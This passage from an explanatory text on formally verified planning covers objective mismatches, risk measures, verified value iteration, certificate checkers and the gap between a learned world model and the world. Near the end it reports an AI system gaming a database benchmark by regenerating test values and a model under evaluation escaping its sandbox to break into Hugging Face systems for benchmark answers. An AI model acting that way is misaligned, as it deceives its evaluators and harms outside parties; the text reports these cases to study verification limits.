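But the old proof had correctly passed the checker, because it was a valid proof of a theorem about the wrong objective. A person noticed the mismatch by asking what the definition was supposed to mean, and an anonymous reviewer later suggested weaker conditions and a simpler proof. For someone who relies on a verified planner, the mismatch is the more important part of this episode, and it means that reviewers should spend their time on the definitions.

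The repair suggests how to do that. Brede and Botta wrote the objective in its most recognisable form, `val′`, even though computing it means listing every course of events, and proved that the fast version, `val`, agrees with it. A climate adviser can see that `val′` is the total reward, which is much harder to see in `val`.

A proof checker does not check the prose around a formal proof. Brede and Botta write that the sum, the average and the modified maximum each fail exactly one condition, but the modified maximum fails two. For [[1], [2]], it gives 3 when the list is flattened first and 4 when it is applied to the inner lists and then to their results. This error doesn't affect their theorem.

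The original gap caused little harm. The emission example in the previous section uses expected value, which meets all three conditions, so the gap does not affect the advice there.

### Is step-by-step evaluation the better objective?

A decision maker who uses `val` can come to want to abandon their own plan, which is a reason to doubt that `val` was the right objective all along. Suppose the decision maker plans to gamble, and the coin leads to U. V is no longer possible, and the same measure now ranks 4 above 2.5, so the decision maker will want to abandon the plan.

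Researchers who study risk call this time inconsistency. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) gives several equivalent definitions of time consistency. Under one of them, if a prospect will look at least as good as another at the next step, whatever happens in between, it must look at least as good now. The whole-problem measure breaks this rule because it ranks the gamble higher at the start, even though the two plans are equal in V and the sure 4 is better in U. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) warns that reapplying the same measure to the remaining payoff in each period can cause time inconsistency, and *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) describes the same problem for agents that learn by trial and error.

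Step-by-step evaluation is time-consistent for any monotone measure, because monotonicity ensures that a preference at the next step also holds at the present one. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) reports a converse that Ruszczyński proved in 2010, which states that under certain conditions every time-consistent evaluation consists of nested one-step measures, as in `val`. Some researchers therefore choose this kind of objective deliberately, although Botta and colleagues arrived at it by accident.

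Few measures have both properties. Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, consider "coherent" measures, which must, among other things, reward diversification and scale with the stakes. Among coherent measures that depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes, only the average and the worst case can be broken down into one-step measures of the same kind. The half-and-half blend belongs to this group but is neither of those two, so it cannot be broken down this way.

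Without the coherence requirement there is a little more room. Beiglböck and colleagues give a new proof of a theorem by Kupper and Schachermayer. It shows that if an evaluation is time-consistent, depends only on the distribution of final outcomes and gives some weight to every possible loss, it must belong to the entropic family. For rewards r, these measures have the form

`−(1/γ) · log (average of e^(−γr))`

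The average is the limit as γ approaches 0, and the worst case is the limit as γ grows without bound. Intermediate values of γ express moderate caution and meet all three of Brede and Botta's conditions. With γ = 0.1, the gamble is worth about 3.80 in U, less than the sure 4. At the start, the gamble plan is worth about 1.72 and the sure plan about 1.80, so the decision maker has no reason to switch. The drawback is that preferences may change when all the stakes double, which some users will find hard to accept.

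Beiglböck and colleagues also question whether an evaluation should depend on final outcomes alone. Two payoffs can have the same distribution even if one becomes known early and the other stays uncertain until the end. The researchers count this timing as part of the risk, and step-by-step evaluation can account for it.

This flexibility makes the numbers harder to explain. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) lists difficulty of interpretation as a drawback of nested measures, and the example shows why. The value 0.625 is not half the worst case plus half the average of any payoff the decision maker will receive. It also depends on how the modeller divides the problem into steps. A 1/4 chance of winning 10 is worth 1.25 if a single draw decides it and 0.625 if two coin tosses do. A robot whose model has ten steps per second could therefore act far more cautiously than one whose model has one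 step per second, even if the risks on the street were identical.

Time consistency is also too easy to obtain to show that an objective is the intended one. Shapiro and Li show that for almost any policy, one can construct one-step measures that make it optimal at every stage, as long as no alternative is uniformly better. These measures are tailored to the policy, so a decision maker would need some independent reason to adopt them.

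Which objective is better depends largely on whether the decision maker can commit to a plan. A delivery robot that executes its policy will not reconsider in state U, and its owner receives only the total, so `val′` seems better. A government can't bind its successors. If they will judge the gamble afresh, they are unlikely to carry out a plan that relies on them to take it, and `val` describes the situation better. Advisers who follow Botta and colleagues in explaining the measure to decision makers would therefore also have to explain when the planner applies it.

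## From a theorem to a program that runs

Botta and colleagues did not prove the faster version of their planner correct. Programmers can close such a gap by proving the fast program correct or by having a verified checker confirm each of its answers. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz tried both in Isabelle on Markov decision processes, which are sequential decision problems where the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

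### Planning without a last step

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's main algorithms handle problems that go on forever. To keep the total reward finite, they multiply a reward i steps ahead by λⁱ, where the discount factor λ is below 1. They defined the value of a policy as the expected discounted total over whole infinite runs, then proved that a simpler step-by-step formula gives the same number. Earlier formalisations had started from the formula. Brede and Botta took the same precaution when they proved that `val` agrees with `val′`.

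The algorithms rest on the Bellman operator L, which turns one estimate v of the states' values into another:

`(L v)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + λ · Σ K(s,a,s′) · v(s′) ]`

Here r is the reward, K(s,a,s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ under action a, and the sum runs over all next states.

L is a contraction, meaning it brings any two estimates closer together. If v and w differ by at most c in every state, their averages over the next states also differ by at most c, and discounting reduces this to λc. Taking the best action can't widen the gap, so L v and L w differ by at most λc. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, exactly one estimate v\* satisfies L v\* = v\*, and repeated application of L approaches it from any starting point. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved that v\* is the optimal value.

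Value iteration applies L again and again. The program can't run forever, so it needs a rule for when to stop. Write ‖v − w‖ for the largest difference between v and w in any state. The verified rule stops once

`‖L v − v‖ < ε(1 − λ) / 2λ`

and returns the policy that looks best according to v′ = L v. To see why this is enough, call the last change δ = ‖v′ − v‖. Since v\* is a fixed point,

`‖v* − v′‖ = ‖L v* − L v‖ ≤ λ‖v* − v‖ ≤ λ(‖v* − v′‖ + δ)`

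and rearranging gives ‖v\* − v′‖ ≤ λδ/(1 − λ), which is less than ε/2. A similar calculation shows that the true value of the returned policy is also within ε/2 of v′. The policy is therefore less than ε worse than the best one.

A world with one state and a reward of 1 per step shows why the factor (1 − λ) matters. With λ = 0.95, the true value is 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, and value iteration from 0 starts with 1, 1.95, 2.85. A programmer who wanted an accuracy of 0.05 might stop when the estimate changes by less than 0.05 in a round. That happens after 60 rounds, when the estimate is still 0.92 too low. Under the verified rule, iteration stops only when the change is below about 0.0013, which takes 131 rounds and leaves an error of 0.024.

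### A gap in a textbook proof

Ordinary value iteration computes all the new values in a round from the previous round's values. The Gauss-Seidel variant overwrites each value as soon as it computes a new one, so later updates in the same round use the new value. It never takes more rounds than the ordinary method and often takes far fewer.

Schäffeler and Abdulaziz followed the proof in Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes and found that it assumes one step without justifying it. The proof requires a single choice of actions that gives every state its highest possible new value. This is easy in ordinary value iteration, where the action chosen in state 1 doesn't affect the new value of state 2. In the Gauss-Seidel variant it does, so the best action for state 1 might in principle be bad for state 2.

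The missing argument goes through the states in order. The new value of state 1 depends only on the action in state 1, so the best action there is the one that maximizes that value. The new value of state 2 may also depend on the new value of state 1, but only after multiplying it by a discounted probability, which is never negative. A higher value in state 1 therefore can't lower the value of state 2, so the best action for state 1 can be kept when choosing the best action for state 2. The same reasoning applies to state 3 and each later state.

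The book also had no proof that the resulting policy is within ε of the optimum. Puterman computes the final policy with an ordinary value iteration step, and the new proof required changing this to a Gauss-Seidel step. The textbook version may still return policies that close to the optimum, but the proof doesn't cover it.

### From mathematics to code

The verified algorithm works with sets, functions and real numbers, which a computer can't run in that form. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used stepwise refinement: they replaced one mathematical object at a time with a data structure and proved that the behaviour stayed the same. For example, a set of actions can become a balanced tree, provided that a search of the tree finds exactly the members of the set. They wrote the proofs for a general set interface instead of a particular tree, so a programmer can switch to a hash table without proving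 the algorithm again. The final version uses an array with one entry per state, each holding a tree of actions with their rewards and transitions. Isabelle then exports the program in Standard ML. The whole development has about 13,000 lines of definitions and proofs, but the part that reads problem files is unproved.

Real numbers are harder to replace. Fractions are exact, but they get longer as the program runs. In the one-state world, the estimate after 131 rounds has a denominator of 20¹³⁰, a number with 170 digits. Floating-point numbers have a fixed size and are much faster, but the processor rounds after every operation, and a theorem about real numbers doesn't cover the accumulated error.

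To measure the loss in performance, Schäffeler and Abdulaziz ran their programs on 47 problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition, with a limit of four hours and 4 GB of memory for each. They set λ to 0.95 and ε to 0.05. They compared their programs with PRISM, an established unverified model checker that also ran in floating point. The numbers of solved problems below are totals of their results over the ten problem families.

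| Method | Verified code, exact fractions | Same algorithm, floating point | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 24 | 41 | 35 |
| Gauss-Seidel value iteration | 19 | 41 | 35 |
| Policy iteration | 14 | 22 | 35 |
| Modified policy iteration | 27 | 42 | 35 |

Policy iteration alternates between computing the value of the current policy and improving that policy. Modified policy iteration only approximates the value.

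Most of the performance loss comes from exact arithmetic. With floating point, the exported value iteration solved more problems than PRISM, although PRISM is a general tool designed for more compact input. With fractions, the same algorithm solved 17 fewer problems. The Gauss-Seidel variant was affected more because its fractions already grow within a single round. Even with exact arithmetic, the value iteration policies are guaranteed only to be within 0.05 of the optimum.

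### One verified step at the end

The stopping rule works for any v, even a guess, because its derivation never assumed that v came from value iteration. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz therefore let a fast, unverified Rust program do all the rounds in floating point, then gave its result to the verified program as a starting point. If one exact application of L changes the values by less than the threshold, the theorem applies, whatever rounding errors or bugs the Rust program had. In the one-state world, a starting value of 19.999 changes by 0.00005 and passes. A wrong value of 15 changes by 0.25, so the verified program would keep iterating.

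This combination solved 40 of the 47 problems, one fewer than floating-point value iteration, and kept the guarantee. It solved all three problems in the "game of life" family, none of which exact value iteration had solved. Storm, another unverified model checker, solved 29 in its exact mode, though it was computing fully optimal values.

A verified program can tolerate rounding errors if it controls their direction. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025), by Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, takes this approach. Its objective is the probability of ever reaching a target state, with no discount, so the usual rule of stopping when the values barely change is unsound. Suppose each attempt by a robot to open a gate succeeds with probability 0.0005, jams the gate for good with probability 0.0005 and otherwise changes nothing. The robot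 will eventually get through with probability 0.5. Value iteration from 0 gives 0.0005 after one round, and a program that stops at changes below 0.001 would return 0.0005.

Interval iteration runs a second sequence downwards from 1. After one round this sequence is at 0.9995, so the answer is clearly still open. The program stops only when the two sequences are close together. Kohlen and colleagues round the result of every operation down in the lower sequence and up in the upper one, which modern processors can do directly. They proved the program correct down to LLVM, a low-level language that compilers translate into machine code. On 49 benchmark problems with a million to a hundred million states, the program was about as fast as the unverified versions.

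The final theorem guarantees that the true probability lies between the two returned bounds, but not that the bounds are close. A program that always returned 0 and 1 would meet the same specification. In the experiments, the bounds were always within 10⁻⁶ of each other. Users can see how wide the interval is, so this weakness is much less dangerous than one that hides a wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that the input is well-formed, but the parser and preprocessing that produce it are unverified.

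### Certificates that a small program can check

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) presents certificates for the same kind of probability. To confirm a claimed upper bound x(s) for every state s, the checker applies one Bellman step to x. If no value rises, the Knaster-Tarski theorem implies that the true probability from each state s is at most x(s).

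The Bellman step alone isn't enough to check a lower bound. If a state outside the target only leads back to itself, its probability of reaching the target is 0, but the step would leave a claimed lower bound of 1 unchanged. The certificate therefore also assigns a finite rank to each state with a positive lower bound, which limits the state's distance from the target. A state's rank must be at least one more than the rank of some next state. The looping state can't meet this condition because its rank would have to be greater than itself.

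Chatterjee and colleagues extended Storm to produce these certificates, and it solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems. Ordinary floating-point rounding often produced invalid certificates, because a tiny error can break one of the inequalities. Directed rounding and smaller steps towards the solution helped. The certificate checks also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

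Storm's own check of the certificates is unverified, so Chatterjee and colleagues built a separate checker in Isabelle and proved it correct. It usually finished within 30 seconds on problems with up to about a million states. Running it roughly doubled the total time, and it ran out of time or memory on some problems that Storm had certified. Storm still builds the decision process from the user's model file, and that step is unverified. If Storm misreads the file, the checker will confirm an answer that is correct for the wrong problem, as happened with the solver Sundance.

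The choice between a verified solver and a verified checker depends on who maintains the code and when the answer is needed. Storm's developers can rewrite their solver without changing any proofs, because the checker stays the same. But a checker can't replace an answer it rejects, so a delivery robot in the middle of a crossing needs a fallback in case its plan fails the check. A verified solver avoids rejections, though it may still run out of time.

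### Problems too large to list

All of these programs store every state, so they cannot handle the delivery robot with a single pedestrian, which has 80 billion states. *Formally Verified Approximate Policy Iteration* (Schäffeler and Abdulaziz, 2024) addresses factored problems, which describe a state by several variables and each action by the few variables it affects. Its example is a ring of n computers, each working or broken. Whether a computer works in the next step depends only on itself and the one before it, so a few small tables replace a list of 2ⁿ states.

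The algorithm approximates the value of a state by a weighted sum of simple functions, such as one that is 1 if machine 3 works and 0 otherwise. Finding the best weights means solving a linear program, which is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Fast solvers are large and complicated, so Schäffeler and Abdulaziz used an unverified one, SoPlex, and verified a checker for its answers.

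The checker relies on a second solution, called the dual. Suppose SoPlex has to maximise x + y subject to 2x + y ≤ 4 and x + 2y ≤ 5, and it returns x = 1 and y = 2, with a total of 3. Checking the two constraints is easy, but how does the checker know that no other solution does better? The dual solution assigns a weight of 1/3 to each constraint. Adding the weighted constraints gives x + y ≤ 3, so 3 is the maximum. (Marabou, a verifier for neural networks, produces certificates based on a similar idea.)

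With 19 machines, or about half a million states, the program solved a linear program with nearly 80,000 constraints and finished in 92 seconds. For larger rings, SoPlex could no longer find an exact solution. The guarantee is also weaker than before. If the weights converge, the computed values differ from the optimal ones by at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest error in a single Bellman step, where γ is the discount factor. The experiment used γ = 0.9, which makes the bound 18 times that error. The program computes this bound, but it may be large, because the simple functions may be too crude to approximate the true values.

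Verification again revealed omissions in the original description of the algorithm. One set of variables was incomplete, and auxiliary variables from different parts of the linear program could have clashed. The verified version still makes a subtler assumption, that the solver always returns the same output for the same input, because Isabelle treats it as a mathematical function. SoPlex behaves this way, but the proof would not cover a solver that gave varying answers.

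### Checking a plan, and checking that there is none

When a planning problem involves no uncertainty, a planner can return a plain list of actions, which serves as its own certificate. A validator starts in the initial state, checks that each action is allowed, applies its effects and then tests whether the goal holds. Even this simple procedure needs a proof, because planning problems are usually written in PDDL, a language with types, action templates and logical conditions whose details are easy to get wrong. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that the widely used validator VAL accepted some faulty plans. On some correct plans, VAL crashed and another validator, INVAL, never finished.

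Abdulaziz and Lammich's validator, proved correct in Isabelle, is competitive with VAL on speed. Its formal definition of a valid plan takes 50 lines, compared with 163 in INVAL and 224 in VAL, although the three tools support somewhat different features. A short definition helps because people have to read it to judge whether it is right. Abdulaziz and Lammich also proved several properties that a correct definition should have, for instance that a well-typed plan never produces a malformed state. They left out constructs that the PDDL grammar allowed but whose meaning was unclear. Abdulaziz and Koller later verified a validator for plans in which actions take time and can overlap (*Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, 2022).

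Certifying that no plan exists is much harder. Such a certificate has to account for every possible course of action, and in the worst case its length grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The effort can be worthwhile for safety. If the goal is defined as a state in which the robot has entered a closed area, a proof that the problem is unsolvable shows that no sequence of the modelled actions can lead there.

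In *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, Wang and Abdulaziz (2025) certify that a temporal planning problem has no solution. A verified program translates the problem into a network of timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. A fast, unverified model checker searches the network, and a verified checker confirms its certificate. They verified the translation because it is complex, and a mistake in it could make a solvable problem look unsolvable. The program that first replaces the action templates with concrete actions is unverified. For problems without durations, Reservoir's *Formally Verified Validator for Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning* provides a certificate checker written and verified in Lean.

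### Proofs about learning

CertRL, a Coq library that Vajjha and colleagues published in 2021, proves that value iteration and policy iteration converge. Both algorithms work from a known model, which includes the transition probabilities. In reinforcement learning, an agent has to learn by trial and error without being given those probabilities. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) therefore classes CertRL, despite its name, as a formalisation of dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes backward induction.

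Zhang's own Lean proof covers Q-learning, one of the oldest learning algorithms. The agent keeps a table with an estimate q(s,a) for every state and action. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in s′, it updates one entry:

`q(s,a) ← q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max over b of q(s′,b) − q(s,a))`

The bracket is the difference between the value suggested by the latest experience and the old estimate, and the step size α determines how far the estimate moves. The theorem is that, with probability 1, the table converges to the optimal values. It requires finitely many states and actions and a fixed policy for choosing actions during learning. Under that policy, the agent must be able to get from any state and action to any other, without being locked into a regular cycle. The step size at time t must be 1/(t + 2)^ν for some ν between 2/3 and 1. Zhang attributes the lower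 limit of 2/3 to the proof technique, not the algorithm.

Published convergence proofs in this field are easy to get wrong, partly because each experience depends on the one before. Zhang cites a peer-reviewed paper whose erratum indicates that a major result was entirely wrong. Proving one equation about expected values, which people would accept at a glance, took around 1,000 lines of Lean, a tenth of the project.

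Convergence means that the error eventually stays below any given tolerance, but the theorem doesn't specify how long that takes. The one-state world with a reward of 1, γ = 0.95 and ν = 0.8 meets all the conditions and has no randomness. Starting from 0, Q-learning reaches about 10.3 after a thousand updates and 19.5 after a million. It takes almost ten million to come within 0.05 of the true value of 20. Zhang expects that proofs of convergence rates can build on the same framework, but had not formalised them.

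The Q-learning theorem guarantees nothing about a neural network after finitely many training steps. It only describes the limit, so even an agent that uses a table could be arbitrarily wrong at any given step. A network also falls outside the theorem's conditions, because an update for one state changes its estimates for others, and because agents usually change how they choose actions as they learn. Zhang proved a similar result for a method that adjusts the weights of a linear formula, but that method only evaluates a fixed policy. The Q-learning theorem shows that the update rule converges to the right values in the simplest setting, which is useful to someone designing an algorithm but not to someone deciding whether to deploy a trained agent.

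For that decision, the stopping rule of value iteration is more useful than the limit theorem. The rule can certify a table of values after any amount of training, because it works on values from any source. But it applies the Bellman operator, which requires transition probabilities that a learning agent doesn't have.

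## What an optimality proof is worth when the world model is learned

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities can estimate them from data and plan with the estimates. The optimality theorem still applies to the estimated model, but not to the world in which the agent acts.

In Brede and Botta's toy climate model, Low emissions always keep a Good world Good, so choosing Low twice earns 3 + 3 = 6. If the modellers overlooked a way for Low to tip the world to Bad, the same choices could earn as little as 2, with 1 for the step into Bad and 1 for choosing Low there. The proved worst case of 6 would still be correct for the model.

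Low remains the best choice here, but only because High is even worse. Suppose we add an action called Medium, which earns 2 in a Good world and always keeps it Good. A verified planner returns Low, because in the model Low twice is worth 6 and Medium twice is worth 4. In the world, however, Low twice guarantees only 2, while Medium twice guarantees 4.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model gap like this one from a requirement gap, which is a difference between what people want and what they wrote down. The mismatch between `val` and the total reward was a requirement gap. A sound proof closes neither gap, because it shows only that the code meets the written requirements in every situation the model includes.

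### How much a small error can cost

The simulation lemma bounds the error in a policy's predicted value when the model is slightly wrong. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, and *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the usual proof and a tighter bound.

The lemma assumes that the world and the model have the same states, actions and rewards, with rewards between 0 and R and a discount factor of g. It also assumes that the model's L1 error is at most e for every state and action. This error is the sum, over all next states, of the absolute difference between the true and modelled probabilities. If e is 0.02, the model misplaces at most one percentage point of probability, because the sum counts misplaced probability twice, once where it is missing and once where it is surplus.

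Now fix a policy. Let V be its value in the world, where the transition probabilities are P, and W its value in the model, where they are Q:

`V(s) = r(s) + g · Σ P(s,s′) · V(s′)`

`W(s) = r(s) + g · Σ Q(s,s′) · W(s′)`

Subtracting the second line from the first and regrouping gives

`V(s) − W(s) = g · Σ (P(s,s′) − Q(s,s′)) · V(s′) + g · Σ Q(s,s′) · (V(s′) − W(s′))`

The last sum is an average of the value errors in the next states. If D is the largest value error in any state, this part is at most gD.

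The other sum is the cost of a single wrong prediction. Values lie between 0 and R/(1 − g). Since P and Q both add up to 1, subtracting the same constant from every V(s′) leaves the sum unchanged. Subtracting the midpoint, R/(2(1 − g)), leaves numbers no larger than R/(2(1 − g)) in size, so this part is at most geR/(2(1 − g)). Together,

`D ≤ g·e·R / (2(1 − g)) + g·D`, and therefore `D ≤ g·e·R / (2(1 − g)²)`

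With g = 0.95, R = 1 and e = 0.02, the bound is 3.8, on a scale where the highest possible value is 20.

That is the error for one policy. To see how much the planner's choice can lose, let b be the best policy in the world and c the policy that is optimal in the model:

`V_b − V_c = (V_b − W_b) + (W_b − W_c) + (W_c − V_c)`

The outer bracketed terms are value errors of at most 3.8 each. The middle term is zero or negative because no policy has a higher value than c in the model. The chosen policy may therefore lose up to 7.6.

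The optimality proof bounds only the middle bracket. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz's verified value iteration, which they ran with the same discount factor, keeps that bracket below 0.05. To reduce the model's share of the loss to 0.05, e would have to be about 0.00013. Estimating a one percent probability to that precision takes more than two million trials of the same action in the same state.

Lobel and Parr noticed that the usual proof overcounts error, because it adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even on trajectories the model already gets wrong. They instead track the probability that the world and the model still share after t steps, which is at least (1 − e/2)ᵗ. This lowers the bound on the value error from 3.8 to 3.19, so the loss is at most about 6.4.

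No better bound on the value error is possible. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step, and in the model it runs forever. With a discount factor of 0.95, its value in the model is 20. If the machine actually has a one percent chance of breaking down permanently at each step, its true value is about 16.8.

The loss can also come close to its limit. Suppose a robot must choose between two jobs. Job A earns 0.18 per step and has a one percent chance per step of leading to a permanent post that earns 1 per step. Job B earns nothing and has a one percent chance per step of leading to a dead end. The learned model swaps the two destinations. Under the model, A is worth 3.03 and B is worth 3.19, so the planner chooses B. Their actual values are 6.22 for A and 0 for B.

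The error grows with the square of 1/(1 − g), so longer horizons make it much larger. At g = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100, and even the sharper bound allows a loss of 99.5. An optimality proof for a learned model with this accuracy and horizon therefore guarantees almost nothing about performance in the world.

### Why planners find the errors

These bounds describe the worst case, but optimisation also makes errors less likely to cancel out on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if a decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than the estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In their illustration, reproduced on the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of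 the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the decision maker should expect the chosen option to be worth that much less than its estimate.

A planner compares far more than three options. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for N plans that are nearly equally good and whose estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. The chosen plan looks better than it is by about σ√(2 log N). For a thousand plans this is 3.7σ, compared with the exact figure of 3.2σ.

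The errors are also largest where the agent has least data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that trained mostly in the main corridor. The robot has hardly any data on the forklifts in a rarely visited shortcut, so its model rates the shortcut as fast and safe, and the planner takes it. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, makes the general point that more thorough search removes the optimiser's own error but not the model's errors in evaluating the chosen plan and the best plan.

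The size of the effect varies in practice. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns on a simulated navigation task. Every planner overestimated its returns, by a little over 2 when planning 10 steps ahead and by about 2.5 at 30 steps. But the value estimates were already optimistic because of how they had been trained. The researchers found no evidence that their method, which adds gradient-based optimisation to sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone did, so a more powerful planner does not always overestimate more.

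*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that when a planner may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, an imprecise world model ranks some pair of policies in strictly the opposite order to their true values. The only exceptions are models that rank all policies in the order of their true values and models that give them all the same value. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the policy's true value but lowers its value in the model, the policies before and after the change are such a pair. If no such change exists for any policy, the model is one of the two exceptions.

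This theorem doesn't show that the planner will choose the worse policy of such a pair, or that the difference is large. The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan if its designer tolerates small reversals. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a model that misplaces one percentage point of probability, ruling out reversals larger than 0.05 limits the effective horizon, 1/(1 − g), to about 2.8 steps, compared with 20 steps at g = 0.95.

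### Planning for the worst model in a set

One remedy is to tell the planner what the model doesn't know. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, points out that if a model reports a forecast as unreliable and the planner treats it as certain, the fault lies in the planning. A robust planner works with a set of possible models and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of them. The Bellman operator then becomes

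`(L v)(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + g · min over P in U(s,a) of Σ P(s′) · v(s′) ]`

where U(s,a) is the set of transition probabilities considered possible for action a in state s. If these sets don't depend on each other, the operator is still a contraction, because taking a minimum can't widen the gap between two estimates any more than taking a maximum can. Value iteration therefore still converges, and the result is a guaranteed value for every model in the set.

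In the two-job example, suppose the set contains every model within an L1 error of 0.02 of the learned one. For job B, the worst model in the set moves the one percent from the good post to the dead end, which leaves B worth 0. For job A, the worst model doubles the chance of the dead end, which leaves A worth 2.61. The robust planner chooses A, and the robot earns 6.22 in the world.

The toy climate problem needs no new algorithm for this, because its planner already plans for the worst case over a list of next states. The modellers can add Bad to the list for Low in Good. The same planner, with the same proof, then computes 2 for Low and chooses Medium.

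The theorem now covers errors in the model, but it assumes that the true probabilities lie in the set. A small set may leave them out. If the set is so large that any action might lead anywhere, all actions have the same worst future and the planner can only compare immediate rewards. A related method, MOReL, redirects poorly known transitions to a permanent bad state, so the planner avoids them. This depends on recognising which transitions are poorly known, so MOReL could miss the warehouse shortcut, which is dangerous because the model's confidence there is misplaced.

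### Bounds from data

Data can help determine how large the set should be. MLCert, a 2019 system for proving statistical guarantees in Rocq, shows how a bound derived from data can become part of a machine-checked proof. It concerns classifiers, which assign labels to inputs, but the same reasoning applies to a model that predicts the next state.

MLCert's holdout theorem uses Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose a classifier has a certain accuracy on m test examples that played no part in its training. The probability that its true accuracy is more than ε below the test accuracy is at most

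`e^(−2ε²m)`

MLCert's developers trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and it classified 95.7 percent of 40,000 test examples correctly. If the bound on its true accuracy is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the margin of error ε is 0.016, so the true accuracy is at least 94 percent.

Testing on the training data gives a much weaker guarantee. The training process may have picked a network that fits the data only by luck, so the bound has to be multiplied by the number of possible networks. For this network, the guaranteed accuracy drops to 53 percent, even with 240,000 examples. Restricting each weight to two bits reduces the number of possible networks and raises the guarantee to 77 percent, although the network becomes slightly less accurate.

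The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs the classifier will later receive, so it doesn't cover poisoned data or a changing environment. For planning, the simulation lemma also needs a bound on the error for every state and action, while a test set bounds only the average. A world model that is right 99 percent of the time could be wrong every time in one percent of situations. A planner that looks for high predicted rewards may choose actions that lead to those situations more often, which changes the distribution on which the bound depends.

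*Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) tries to account for this shift. Its certificate starts with the improvement that the world model predicts over the policy that collected the data. It then subtracts a penalty that depends on the model's error on that data and on how much the new planner relies on actions that are rare in it. If the result is positive, the estimated bound favours the new planner. This is a sensible test of whether to trust a model, but the error is itself an estimate, so a positive result doesn't prove that the new planner will do better in the real world.

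Delgrange proposes to make such measurements a permanent part of the world model. The agent would learn a compact model that a verifier can analyse, together with an estimate of its abstraction error, meaning how far the compact model's transitions and rewards differ from those of the environment. It would update this estimate as it collected data, and the verifier would mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until the robot knew more about it. (The Guaranteed Safe AI programme would also base safety proofs on an explicit world model.)

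A related technique, safe policy improvement, keeps all the models consistent with the data and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. The established methods need a lot of data and work mainly for small, finite problems. Delgrange also acknowledges that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored environment. The first assumption fails when the agent changes its policy, and the second when it enters new places. For now, this is more a research agenda than a source of usable certificates.

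### Why no proof can close the model gap

Each of these methods replaces an assumption about the world with a weaker one. Krentsel and colleagues argue that in an open and changing world, such replacements can never produce a proof that needs no assumptions about the world. The claim "this model includes everything relevant" is about what the model leaves out, so nobody can establish it by reasoning inside the model. Enlarging the model doesn't help, because the same claim would have to be established for the larger model. Real-world testing partly avoids the problem, but some conditions are too rare, expensive or dangerous to test, and others don't exist yet.

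They allow exceptions for tightly bounded problems. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and if someone wants only the correct sum under fixed logical rules, the model can be complete. A question about the chip's timing or its behaviour in the heat needs a larger model, which may have gaps.

Automated search makes overlooked gaps more harmful. Krentsel and colleagues describe an AI system that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. The system reported about six times the throughput by regenerating the benchmark's predictable values on demand instead of storing them. Its solution passed every correctness test but would have been useless to a customer with their own data. In July 2026, an OpenAI model under evaluation escaped from a sandbox that its evaluators had assumed was isolated, and broke into the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face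 to look for solutions to the benchmark it was being tested on.

The gap is not necessarily large. A model may fit well for years, but it can also go out of date, so Krentsel and colleagues recommend monitoring important assumptions while the system runs.

### Verifying the choice instead of the outcome

If nobody can prove what an action will do in the world, perhaps the proof should instead cover the agent's choices given its beliefs, which is what Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) propose to verify in *Verifying autonomous systems*. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), a more technical account of the method, replaces the usual safety requirement that nothing bad ever happens with the requirement that the agent never believes that something bad happens. The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes to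 be unsafe.

A model checker can verify the choices of an agent with explicit beliefs, goals and plans without a detailed model of the world. It runs the agent's program with every combination of incoming perceptions and checks each choice. Fisher and colleagues used this method on a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. They verified that if the robot believes it can leave an area, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty. The robot may still miss a person under the rubble. If engineers can separately show that the sensors detect people reliably and the motors work, we can conclude that the robot finds the person or the area really is empty.

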